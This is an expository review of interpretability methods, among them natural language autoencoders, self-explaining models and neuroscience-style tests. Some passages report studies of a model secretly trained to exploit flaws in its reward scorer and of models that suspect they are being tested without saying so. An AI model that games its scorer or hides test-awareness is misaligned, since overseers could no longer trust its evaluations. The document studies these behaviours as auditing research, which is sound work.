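Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use other tests besides the reconstruction score. In one experiment, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The NLA's description at the end of that line suggested that the next line would end in "rabbit". They edited the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation. About half the time, this changed the rhyme as intended, usually to "mouse" or "house".

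The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the added vector might just have promoted that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and adding the resulting vector produced more odd answers than adding a random vector. This is good evidence that the activation carried information about the reward and that the model used it. Šekrst and Geld point out that the result doesn't show whether the activation represented a belief, a record of the instructions or something else. The model's original behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

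The researchers also used NLAs to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions suggested this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned it in its output. The rate generally fell when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way.

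Researchers can also use NLAs to generate hypotheses, which they then check by other means. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the NLA descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the answer. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which translated prompts were paired with untranslated answers. However, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) report in *Would this change your answer?* that Opus could guess the cause in each of the four published cases from a description of the behaviour alone. They knew the causes when they wrote the behaviour descriptions, so hindsight may have made the guesses easier.

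Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs often make false claims about the input, so they recommend trusting recurring themes more than specific details. They also note that the verbaliser may infer things that the activation doesn't contain, and that NLAs currently give no insight into the algorithms a model uses or how its representations combine across layers. Šekrst and Geld object that the advice to check descriptions by other methods is hardest to follow where NLAs are most needed, such as in detecting deception, because nobody knows the right answer there.

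### Training a model to explain itself

An explainer can also learn from questions whose answers researchers already know. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used existing interpretability methods to produce the answers, then trained language models to give them directly. They asked whether models have what they call privileged access, meaning that a model can explain itself better than another model can. Training changes the explainer and not the target model, so a model that "explains itself" is a retrained copy explaining the original.

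In the first task, the explainer received the direction of an SAE feature from Llama 3.1 8B and described the text that activates it. Another language model judged how closely the answer matched an existing description. Li and colleagues also tested the explainers on whole activation vectors, which the explainers hadn't seen in training. The score for this second task was the correlation between the real pattern of activity and the one a simulator predicted from the description. Both scores in the table are out of 100.

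| Explainer | SAE features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (same as target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, activations aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Copying the description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The second task was to predict the result of activation patching, a kind of interchange intervention. For example, the target might complete "Paris is the capital of" with an activation patched in from a sentence about Rome. The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what. In the third task, the target answered a multiple-choice question that came with a hint, and the explainer had to predict what the target would answer without the hint. The table shows how often the whole prediction was correct.

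| Task | Target | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Patching | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Removing a hint | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 56.7% |

Each model explained itself better than the other model explained it. Training was essential, since an untrained Qwen got only 5.0% of the patching questions and 8.9% of the hint questions right.

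### Shared architecture, weights or training data

Llama 3 8B explained Llama 3.1 8B equally well, but their shared architecture may not be the reason, because their activations are also nearly the same. Li and colleagues measured a similarity of 97% between the two, compared with 0.1% for Qwen. Networks trained from different random starts don't normally store the same information in the same coordinates, so the two Llamas probably also share much of their training history. The weights don't have to be identical, though. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that a natural language autoencoder can work on lightly retrained versions of its target, with reconstruction noticeably worse only for the largest model.

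*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) attributes the advantage to architecture, because a model works in its own representational space while another model has to learn a translation. The 70B model's results support the point about translation, since fitting a map between the two models' activations before training raised its score on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8. But the coordinates of that space depend on the weights as well as the architecture. Shuffling the entries of a model's residual stream and rearranging its weights to match would leave its architecture and outputs the same, but an explainer made from the original model would receive scrambled activations.

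Coordinates can't explain the whole advantage, because the largest gap came from the hint task, which gives the explainer no activations. Even in the patching task, Qwen predicted itself correctly 59.9% of the time without the activation, more often than Llama predicted Qwen with it. A copy of Qwen can probably predict many of Qwen's answers by answering the questions itself. However, Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change each other's behaviour. Llama trained on data about Qwen predicted Qwen as well as Qwen predicted itself, and the same was true with the models swapped.

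Shared knowledge can also make an explainer look better than it is. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) taught a target model facts about invented people, then had a verbaliser turn the target's activations into text using two earlier methods (not NLAs). When the verbaliser hadn't learned the facts itself, it got none of them right. In a further test, where only the verbaliser had learned such facts, the trained method still gave the "correct" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these answers were lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but the verbaliser could also recognise a name from the activation and supply the rest from its own memory.

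The same problem affects one of the NLA's most impressive results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested it on a model that Anthropic had secretly trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. The model had learned of these flaws from invented research documents. AI agents with an NLA could identify the documents as the cause without seeing the training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help. But the verbaliser was itself a copy of the secretly trained model, so its output may have come from its own training on the documents instead of from the activations. Giving it activations from an ordinary model would help distinguish the two. If its output still mentioned the flaws, that information would come from its own weights. An auditor might still find that useful, but it wouldn't show that the target's activations represented the flaws when it answered.

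Qwen and Llama differ in weights, training data and architecture at once, so comparing them can't separate the effects of each. To do that, researchers could train several networks, or siblings, with the same architecture and data but different random starts. They could then choose one as the target, fit a map between its activations and a sibling's, and compare a retrained copy of the target with the retrained sibling. Any remaining advantage for the copy would come from its particular weights, and questions that the siblings answer differently would be the most informative. Repeating the comparison with siblings trained on different data would show the effect of data, and using another architecture trained on the same data would show the effect of architecture.

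### Which claims these explainers can support

Verbal explainers are best suited to representational claims, provided that they reveal more than someone could learn by reading the input. Many tests don't check this. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues found that on a common set of factual questions, a Llama model given only the input text averaged 64%, the same as the better of their two methods. Bazzani and Mossing did check, by asking Qwen3-8B for a writer's native language or age group, or the period of a book. Qwen was nearly always more accurate when given NLA descriptions than when given the text itself, which suggests that its activations contain information it can't readily report.

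The evidence that these explainers help predict what a network will do is mixed. The explainers that Li, Guo and colleagues trained can predict the results of experiments like those in their training data. Karvonen and colleagues tested more varied behaviour. They asked an AI agent to predict whether edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, and access to an NLA didn't improve its predictions. In one example, a Gemma model misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but explicitly connected them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

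A verbal description alone doesn't support a mechanistic claim. An NLA receives one vector after the target has computed it, and even a correct prediction about patching doesn't reveal the steps in between. A false description may still suggest a useful experiment, as a how-possibly model can. Šekrst and Geld propose editing the explanatory part of a description and checking whether the reconstructed vector changes. If it doesn't, researchers should mark that part as unverified. If it does, they can add the difference to the target's activation and see whether the target behaves as the explanation predicts. This would test whether the target uses the information as described, but not how the earlier layers computed it.

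## Tests that separate a correct mechanism from a good fit

A test supports a mechanistic claim only if an explainer with the wrong mechanism would probably fail it. Researchers can check this by trying the test on a target whose mechanism they know because they built or simulated it. Several groups have done this, and explainers that were clearly wrong passed some widely used tests.

### Predicting more data of the same kind

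Neuroscientists often rank artificial networks as models of the visual system by how well weighted sums of their units predict recorded neurons' responses to new images. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested whether this ranking would identify the right network if it were among the candidates. They replaced the brain with a target network whose architecture they knew. The six candidates included convolutional networks, a vision transformer and CORnet-S, a recurrent network, in which signals also loop back. One candidate always had the target's architecture, usually with different random starting weights. They recorded 3,000 units per layer without noise, which is better than the conditions in any real experiment.

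For most layers, the correct architecture had the highest score. But for several layers in three of the six targets, another architecture scored higher. For example, ResNet18 has no feedback connections, yet CORnet-S, a recurrent model, scored highest for some of its layers. A researcher who trusted those scores would have concluded that ResNet18 was recurrent.

Han and colleagues then tested whether the scores could show if a target used convolution or attention. They compared each target with 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers, none of them identical to the target. The two families' regression scores did not differ significantly in 10 of the 54 target layers. Centred kernel alignment, a score that compares which images two layers represent as similar, had ranked the correct architecture highest for every target in the earlier test, but it failed to separate the two families in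 15 of the 54 layers. Even where the averages differed, the scores of individual networks overlapped in almost every layer, so the conclusion could depend on which few networks a researcher tried.

The target was also easier to identify with photographs and synthetic objects than with textures and noise, even for early layers, although the texture set's small size (135 images against about 3,000) may explain part of the difference. With real recordings from macaques, very different networks scored almost equally in three of four visual areas. AlexNet predicted the brain about as well as it predicted a second AlexNet, so a higher score would be little evidence of whether the brain resembles AlexNet.

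Noise creates another problem, which Genkin and Engel (2020) studied with simulated spikes in *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models*. They described a neuron's changing activity as a ball that random kicks push around a landscape of hills and valleys, where each valley is a level of activity to which the neuron tends to return. They generated spikes from a known landscape, then fitted a flexible model to those spikes by adjusting the model's landscape step by step.

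The model recovered the true landscape early in fitting. Further fitting added false features but hardly changed its predictions of new data, so a long series of models with different landscapes predicted about equally well. The data used to choose among them were also noisy, so the choice depended largely on chance. In some simulations the selected model matched the true landscape, and in others it had false features.

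Genkin and Engel fit the model to separate samples of data and compare fits of equal complexity. True features appear in every sample, while those that come from noise vary. This method recovered the known landscapes. In recordings from monkeys' visual cortex, it found two valleys, which suggests that the neurons switch between states of strong and weak firing. But agreement between fits, like the stability of transcoder features across training runs, can't expose an error that all the fits share.

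### Stepping, ramping and the list of candidates

A model comparison can only select among the models it includes. This limitation mattered in a dispute about the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of the parietal cortex. When a monkey watches moving dots and decides which way they are going, the average firing rate of many LIP neurons climbs gradually. The usual explanation is that these neurons add up evidence over time. However, the average can climb gradually even if the firing rate doesn't do so on any single trial. If a neuron jumps from 10 to 50 spikes per second at a different moment on each trial, the average over many trials rises smoothly.

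In 2015, Kenneth Latimer, Jonathan Pillow and colleagues compared a ramping model with a stepping model on single trials and found more support for stepping. Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on “Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps”*, objected that the result rested on unsupported assumptions about when the neurons accumulate evidence, and that models of gradual accumulation explain the existing data better. Latimer, Yates and colleagues replied in *Response to Comment on “Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex”* that these points, including possible extensions of the standard models, had no bearing on their findings.

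*Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons* first gave both models a more realistic account of spiking, and the stepping model was still the better description of more neurons. After also extending the ramping model, the paper attributed the responses to both stepping and nonlinear ramping, as its title indicates.

A missing candidate can decide the result. Suppose a neuron's true firing rate in eight successive time bins is 10, 10, 10, 20, 40, 50, 50 and 50 spikes per second, so that it climbs through the middle bins and is flat before and after.

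| Model | Total squared error |
|---|---|
| Best straight ramp | 312 |
| Best single step | 150 |
| Ramp with a flat start and a flat end | 22 |

Someone who compares only the straight ramp with the step will conclude that the neuron steps, and more trials will only make them more certain. The ramp with flat ends has more free parameters than the other two models, so a fair comparison has to penalise it for that, but with enough trials it would still score best.

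Other groups have found it hard to distinguish ramps from steps on single trials. In *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements*, a study of dopamine signals before self-timed movements, a ramp better described about half the trials and a step the other half. The paper argues for ramps based on three other lines of evidence. It also cites a suggestion that different sampling choices can reverse the result on synthetic data whose true dynamics are known.

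Recording many neurons together has probably helped more than refining the models. In *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*, Talluri and Nienborg (2024) describe simultaneous recordings of hundreds of neurons in macaques, which support gradual accumulation with random fluctuations. Individual cells could still step, because single neurons can step while the population as a whole ramps, according to the modelling study *Cortical circuit-based lossless neural integrator for perceptual decision-making*. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports that LIP and the superior colliculus, a midbrain area that receives signals from it, have similar average activity but different dynamics on single trials. An explainer fitted to the averages could therefore fit both areas and be wrong about at least one.

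### New kinds of input

A wrong explanatory model often predicts well because two signals are correlated in the data, so either can substitute for the other. A new kind of input can separate them. Far-from-equilibrium recording does this by measuring a circuit before distant neurons become correlated. Han and colleagues suggest designing images that separate the signals. For example, testing whether widely separated parts of an image interact in their effect on a neuron could distinguish a densely connected network from one with only local connections.

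In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) ran such a test on a simulated zebrafish larva. The simulation includes the fish's body, the surrounding water and a circuit of 36 neural units that makes the fish follow moving stripes. They trained explainers on three patterns of stripe motion and held out a fourth for the final test.

A language model wrote the explainers as short programs, and a search procedure kept improving the ones that best predicted activity on familiar patterns. In one search, the language model could write any program that predicted each moment from the one before. In the other, it also received hints about the circuit, which were the order of the stages, the role of the visual and motor inputs, and a mask showing which connections existed. The hints didn't include the strength of any connection or whether it was excitatory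 or inhibitory.

The table shows the program with the best search score and the median of the 50 best programs from each search. Activity ranges from 0 to 1, so a prediction error of 0.01 is 1% of the range. The connection error measures how far the program's Jacobian is from the true circuit's.

| Programs | Error on familiar patterns | Error on the new pattern | Connection error |
|---|---|---|---|
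| Free search, best | 0.00005 | 0.140 | 8.33 |
| Free search, median | 0.00009 | 0.0083 | 7.58 |
| Search with hints, best | 0.00001 | 0.00027 | 0.26 |
| Search with hints, median | 0.00004 | 0.00030 | 0.34 |

The best program from the free search predicted familiar patterns almost ten times as accurately as standard forecasting methods, but on the new pattern its error was 2,800 times as large. In the true circuit, 24 units in a later stage depend only on the current activity of eight units in an earlier stage. The program relied instead on nonexistent connections among the 24 units. This shortcut probably worked because the earlier units move at most 1% of the way towards a new level in each millisecond, so a later unit's activity one millisecond ago is nearly as informative as its real input.

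The program with hints recovered which connections were excitatory, which were inhibitory, and their relative strengths. Leaving out the false connections doesn't count as a success, because the hints had ruled them out. The program's equation also differed from the circuit's. The circuit's units apply an S-shaped curve to a weighted sum, and a few also respond to the smaller of two inputs. The program used small networks of leaky ReLUs (ReLUs that let a little of a negative input through), followed by an S-shaped curve. Correct wiring and a flexible nonlinearity were enough, as they were for Yoon's graph network on the ring. But the simulation had no measurement noise or hidden neurons, so recordings from a real fish would be a harder test.

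The program with hints also had the lowest error on familiar patterns, so ranking by that error would have picked the right program here. But an error of 0.00005 already looks perfect, so someone who had run only the free search would have had no reason to look further.

On the new pattern, programs from the free search had a median error of less than 1% of the range, but their median connection error was nearly as large as that of the program that failed badly. An explainer with the wrong wiring can therefore do fairly well on one new kind of input.

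A correct mechanism can also fail a prediction test. Lueckmann and colleagues ran the true circuit without its visual input, which a forecaster given only past activity would also lack. The circuit's activity died away, and it predicted worse than a method that extended the average of past activity.

### Hidden parts that the fit never used

Experimenters can also test a model against any parts of the target that they can observe but didn't use in the fitting. The conductance-based model of the retina passed such a test for most of its inferred conductances. This kind of test is much harder to run on a linear-nonlinear model because, as *Inferring hidden structure in multilayered neural circuits* notes, such models don't map directly onto a circuit's anatomy.

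Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, modelled the salamander retina as a convolutional network with three layers, one for each stage at which the retina strongly cuts off weak signals. They trained it to predict the spikes of ganglion cells, the retina's output neurons, in response to jittering photographs. Each of its two hidden layers had eight types of unit. The network predicted the spikes nearly as accurately as the cells' variability allows, and much better than a linear-nonlinear model did.

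The researchers then compared the hidden units with recordings of 43 interneurons, the cells that carry signals between the light receptors and the ganglion cells. The recordings came from other retinas responding to flickering checkerboards, which the researchers also showed to the network. For each interneuron, they looked for the most similar unit among the 16 types at each location, without fitting any weights. The best matches were about as close as the best matches between recorded interneurons. The similarity between real cells is a sensible upper limit for the same reason that inter-animal transforms are a sensible mapping.

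This is much stronger evidence than a good linear fit from hundreds of units. Searching many units for the best match raises the score by chance, but the comparison between interneurons also involved a search, which partly offsets this. *Mapping nonlinear receptive field structure in primate retina at single cone resolution* reports a similar success in primates, where the parts of a layered model matched the known anatomy of the bipolar cells that feed one type of ganglion cell.

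A model can have the right parts but combine them incorrectly. When a regularly flashing light skips a flash, some ganglion cells fire a burst at about the time they would have responded to the missing flash. In *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019) reduced a network of this kind to the few units that mattered most for the burst. They found one pathway that responds to darkening (OFF) and two that respond to brightening (ON). In the 2023 paper, Maheswaranathan and colleagues instead found two OFF pathways and one ON pathway. Both circuits reproduce how the burst's timing depends on the flash rate. The interneuron recordings don't show which circuit the retina uses, if it uses either, and both papers present their circuits as hypotheses for experiments.

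The retina model also shows that failure on new input need not mean the form is wrong. Real ganglion cells can respond differently when an object moves against its background than when the whole scene moves together. Networks trained on jittering photographs, which never showed an object moving separately from its background, didn't reproduce this difference, but networks trained on films of swimming fish did.

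### Correct hidden states with incorrect dynamics

A match between hidden parts usually means that their values agree. In *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, Zang, Hao and Cai (2026) tested whether explainers that recover the right values also recover the rule by which those values change. Their target was a simulated Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, which has three gate variables, *n*, *m* and *h*. The explainers learned only from the current and the voltage. The researchers built in some general structure, such as hidden variables that settle towards a level set by the voltage, but didn't reveal the gates or how many there were.

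After training, they fitted a mapping from the explainer's hidden variables and the voltage to the three gates. They also used the mapping to convert the explainer's rates of change into rates for the gates, and compared these with the rates given by the true equations. The table shows the results for the fast gate *m* when the experimenter sets the voltage. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The scores in each row come from the same data points.

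| Hidden variables in the explainer | Value of *m*, from voltage alone | Value of *m*, from voltage and hidden variables | Rate of change of *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.976 | 0.992 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.976 | 0.994 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.976 | 0.994 | 0.11 |

The explainers seem to have found *m* almost exactly, but they are badly wrong about how it changes. Part of the apparent success comes from the mapping, since the voltage alone predicts *m* with a score of 0.976. The rest of the explanation lies in how quickly *m* responds. In the true equations, a gate moves towards a level *m*_∞ at the rate

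$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \frac{m_\infty(V) - m}{\tau(V)}$$

Suppose *m* is 0.50, *m*_∞ is 0.52 and τ is 0.1 milliseconds. The gate is then opening at 0.2 per millisecond. If the explainer puts *m* at 0.52, it is off by only 0.02, but even the correct equation would now give a rate of zero. An error in the value causes an error in the rate that is 1/τ times as large, so fast gates are the most sensitive. The explainer's own dynamics add a second error, which can cancel the first or make it worse. Two explainers with almost identical scores for the value of *m* can therefore have very different scores for its rate.

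Zang and colleagues checked that a correct mechanism would score well on the test by applying a linear and a nonlinear change of coordinates to the true gate variables. The rates scored 0.995 and 0.970. The gap also appeared in a general-purpose sequence model, which predicted the neuron's responses better than the structured explainers but scored 0.993 for the value of *m* and only 0.41 for its rate. Larger mappings didn't close the gap for the structured explainers, though Zang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the models and mappings they tried.

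When Zang and colleagues tried the mapping on new kinds of experiment, the average score for the values of all three gates was only 0.38 with three hidden variables, compared with 0.84 with six. Yet prediction error had dropped sharply as the number of hidden variables rose to three, where it became almost identical across training runs, and it fell only gradually after that. Because there are three gates, this pattern looks like a discovery of the true mechanism and could easily have misled a researcher who didn't know the answer.

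They also compared two explainers that learn explicit equations, one with the experimenter's input and one without. Both scored about 0.74 at recovering the gates' values in new experiments. But when the experimenter set the voltage, the explainer with the input scored 0.63 for its rates of change, while the one without it scored −0.12, which is worse than guessing the average.

### Changing the original model

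Interventions test causes directly, and Ameisen and colleagues use them to check their attribution graphs. They change a feature's contribution inside the original language model, let the later layers run, and compare the resulting changes in later features and the output with those the graph implies.

In the earlier example, a feature with an activation of 4 contributes 2 to the input of a later feature. To switch off the first feature, the researchers subtract 4 times its decoder vectors from the model's MLP outputs. If the edge is right and no other route connects the two features, the later feature's input should fall by 2. If the input stays the same, the edge is wrong or something else in the model has compensated.

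The measured effects mostly matched the graphs in direction and pattern, and Arora and colleagues' groups of neurons mostly passed a similar check. This agreement is much stronger evidence of a correct mechanism than the local replacement model's exact match with the original, because the error terms guarantee that match, while a graph could easily have implied the wrong effects.

An explainer can correctly predict the result of an intervention without sharing the target's intermediate steps. Suppose the target computes *B* = 2*A* and then *C* = 3*B*, while the explainer computes *C* = 6*A* directly. When *A* is 1, both give *C* = 6. Setting *A* to 0 gives 0 in both, and setting it to 2 gives 12, so no change to *A* alone can expose the missing step. To expose it, the experimenter can set *A* to 0 while holding *B* at its original value of 2. *C* then stays at 6 in the target, but the explainer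 predicts 0.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal relevance from causal role in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. If intervening on part of a network changes the network's behaviour, that part is causally relevant, but several accounts of what it does may predict the same change.

The rest of the system also reacts to the intervention. Hu and colleagues cite work on language models in which later components partly made up for attention heads that researchers had removed, to a degree that varied with the input. Removing a part can therefore have little effect even when that part matters a great deal in normal operation. An intervention can also exaggerate how much the system depends on a part. In zebra finches, briefly silencing one song region disrupts singing at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing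 seems to disturb circuits further along.

Comparing several interventions can distinguish accounts that a single intervention can't. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to remember a planned movement through a short delay. Neurons in both halves of a frontal motor area carry the plan. Each half might keep the plan by itself, the two might hold spare copies, or each might need the other. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity was disturbed but soon returned to the pattern for the planned movement. When they silenced both, the pattern did not return before the delay ended. This fits two halves that can each hold the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing only one half would have shown that the plan survives, but not that it survives because of the other half.

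### Which test exposes which mismatch

The table lists these tests against the three ways an explainer's form can differ from its target's. "False features" are units that the explainer's sparsity rule creates but the target does not have.

| Test | Wrong nonlinearity | Wrong wiring or a missing step | False features | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting familiar inputs | Only if the error is large within the data | Rarely | Rarely | A shortcut that works throughout the data |
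| Comparing fits to separate samples | No | No | Only those that come from noise | An error that every fit shares |
| Predicting new kinds of input | Yes, if the inputs leave the fitted range | Yes, if the inputs break the correlation behind the shortcut | Yes, if the inputs separate what the training data kept together | Different steps that compute the same function |
| Comparing the values of hidden parts | Sometimes | Yes, if a part has no counterpart | Yes, if a feature has no counterpart | Correct values with wrong dynamics or connections |
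| Comparing slopes or rates of change | Yes | Yes for direct connections, but not for a skipped step | Often | A shortcut with the same overall slope |
| Changing one part | Yes, if the change is large enough | Yes for connections that have no real effect | Yes for features that have no real effect | A wrong route between the right endpoints |
| Changing one part and holding another fixed | Yes, if the change is large enough | Yes, including missing steps | Yes for features that have no real effect | A different calculation inside one part |

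Each "yes" holds only if the experimenter chose inputs or interventions for which the rival explainers predict different results. When they all predict the same result, an intervention is no better at telling them apart than another held-out photograph.

### A design for one decisive experiment

To test whether a method for building explainers can detect both a multiplication and an intermediate step, a researcher can build a target from two bilinear layers with one neuron each. The first layer computes *p* = *x*₁*x*₂ and writes it to the residual stream. The second computes *y* = *p* *x*₃. In the training data, *x*₁ and *x*₂ vary independently between 2.5 and 3.5, and *x*₃ varies between 1 and 2.

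Three explainers fit these data well. The first has the target's form. The second has the right wiring but adds instead of multiplying in the first step, with *p* = 3*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ − 9. Its error in *p* is (*x*₁ − 3)(*x*₂ − 3), which is at most 0.25, so its error in *y* is at most 0.5. The third also predicts *p* correctly, but its second layer doesn't use *p* and instead computes *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ directly from the original inputs, which are still available there.

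The experiment is a single swap between two runs. The main run uses the familiar input (3, 3, 2), and the other uses *x*₁ = 4 and *x*₂ = 1, which lies outside the training range. The researcher replaces the first layer's output in the main run with the output from the other run, then makes the same swap in each explainer, using the explainer's own prediction of that output.

| Network | *y* on the main input | First-layer output from the other run | *y* after the swap |
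|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 18 | 4 | 8 |
| Explainer with the target's form | 18 | 4 | 8 |
| Explainer that adds in the first step | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| Explainer that skips the intermediate step | 18 | 4 | 18 |

The swap separates all three because it combines an unfamiliar input with a change to the intermediate value. Either one alone would leave two explainers with the same answer. If the researcher only ran the networks on (4, 1, 2), the explainer that skips the step would correctly give 8. If they only set *p* to zero on the main input, the explainer that adds would correctly give 0.

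To make the result trustworthy, the researcher should write down each explainer's prediction before running the target. They should train each explainer several times and use only swaps where the predictions differ by much more than the explainers' ordinary errors. They also need a control swap that should change nothing. For example, if the other run has *x*₁ = 4.5 and *x*₂ = 2, the product is still 9 and the target should still output 18. If it doesn't, the swapping procedure is faulty.

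The test can also reject every candidate. If the target gave 5 after the main swap, all three explainers would be wrong, regardless of how they ranked on held-out data. The comparison of stepping with ramping could not reject both models, because one was bound to score higher.

In a language model, the researcher can swap a whole MLP output between two prompts in the same way. A transcoder predicts every number in that output, so the researcher doesn't have to decide which feature corresponds to *p*. But the swap doesn't show how the first layer computes the product. An explainer that computes ((*x*₁ + *x*₂)² − (*x*₁ − *x*₂)²)/4 gives the same *p* as the target for every input, so it would pass every swap of the layer's output. To tell the two apart, the researcher would have to change something inside the layer, such as the output of the neuron's gate filter.
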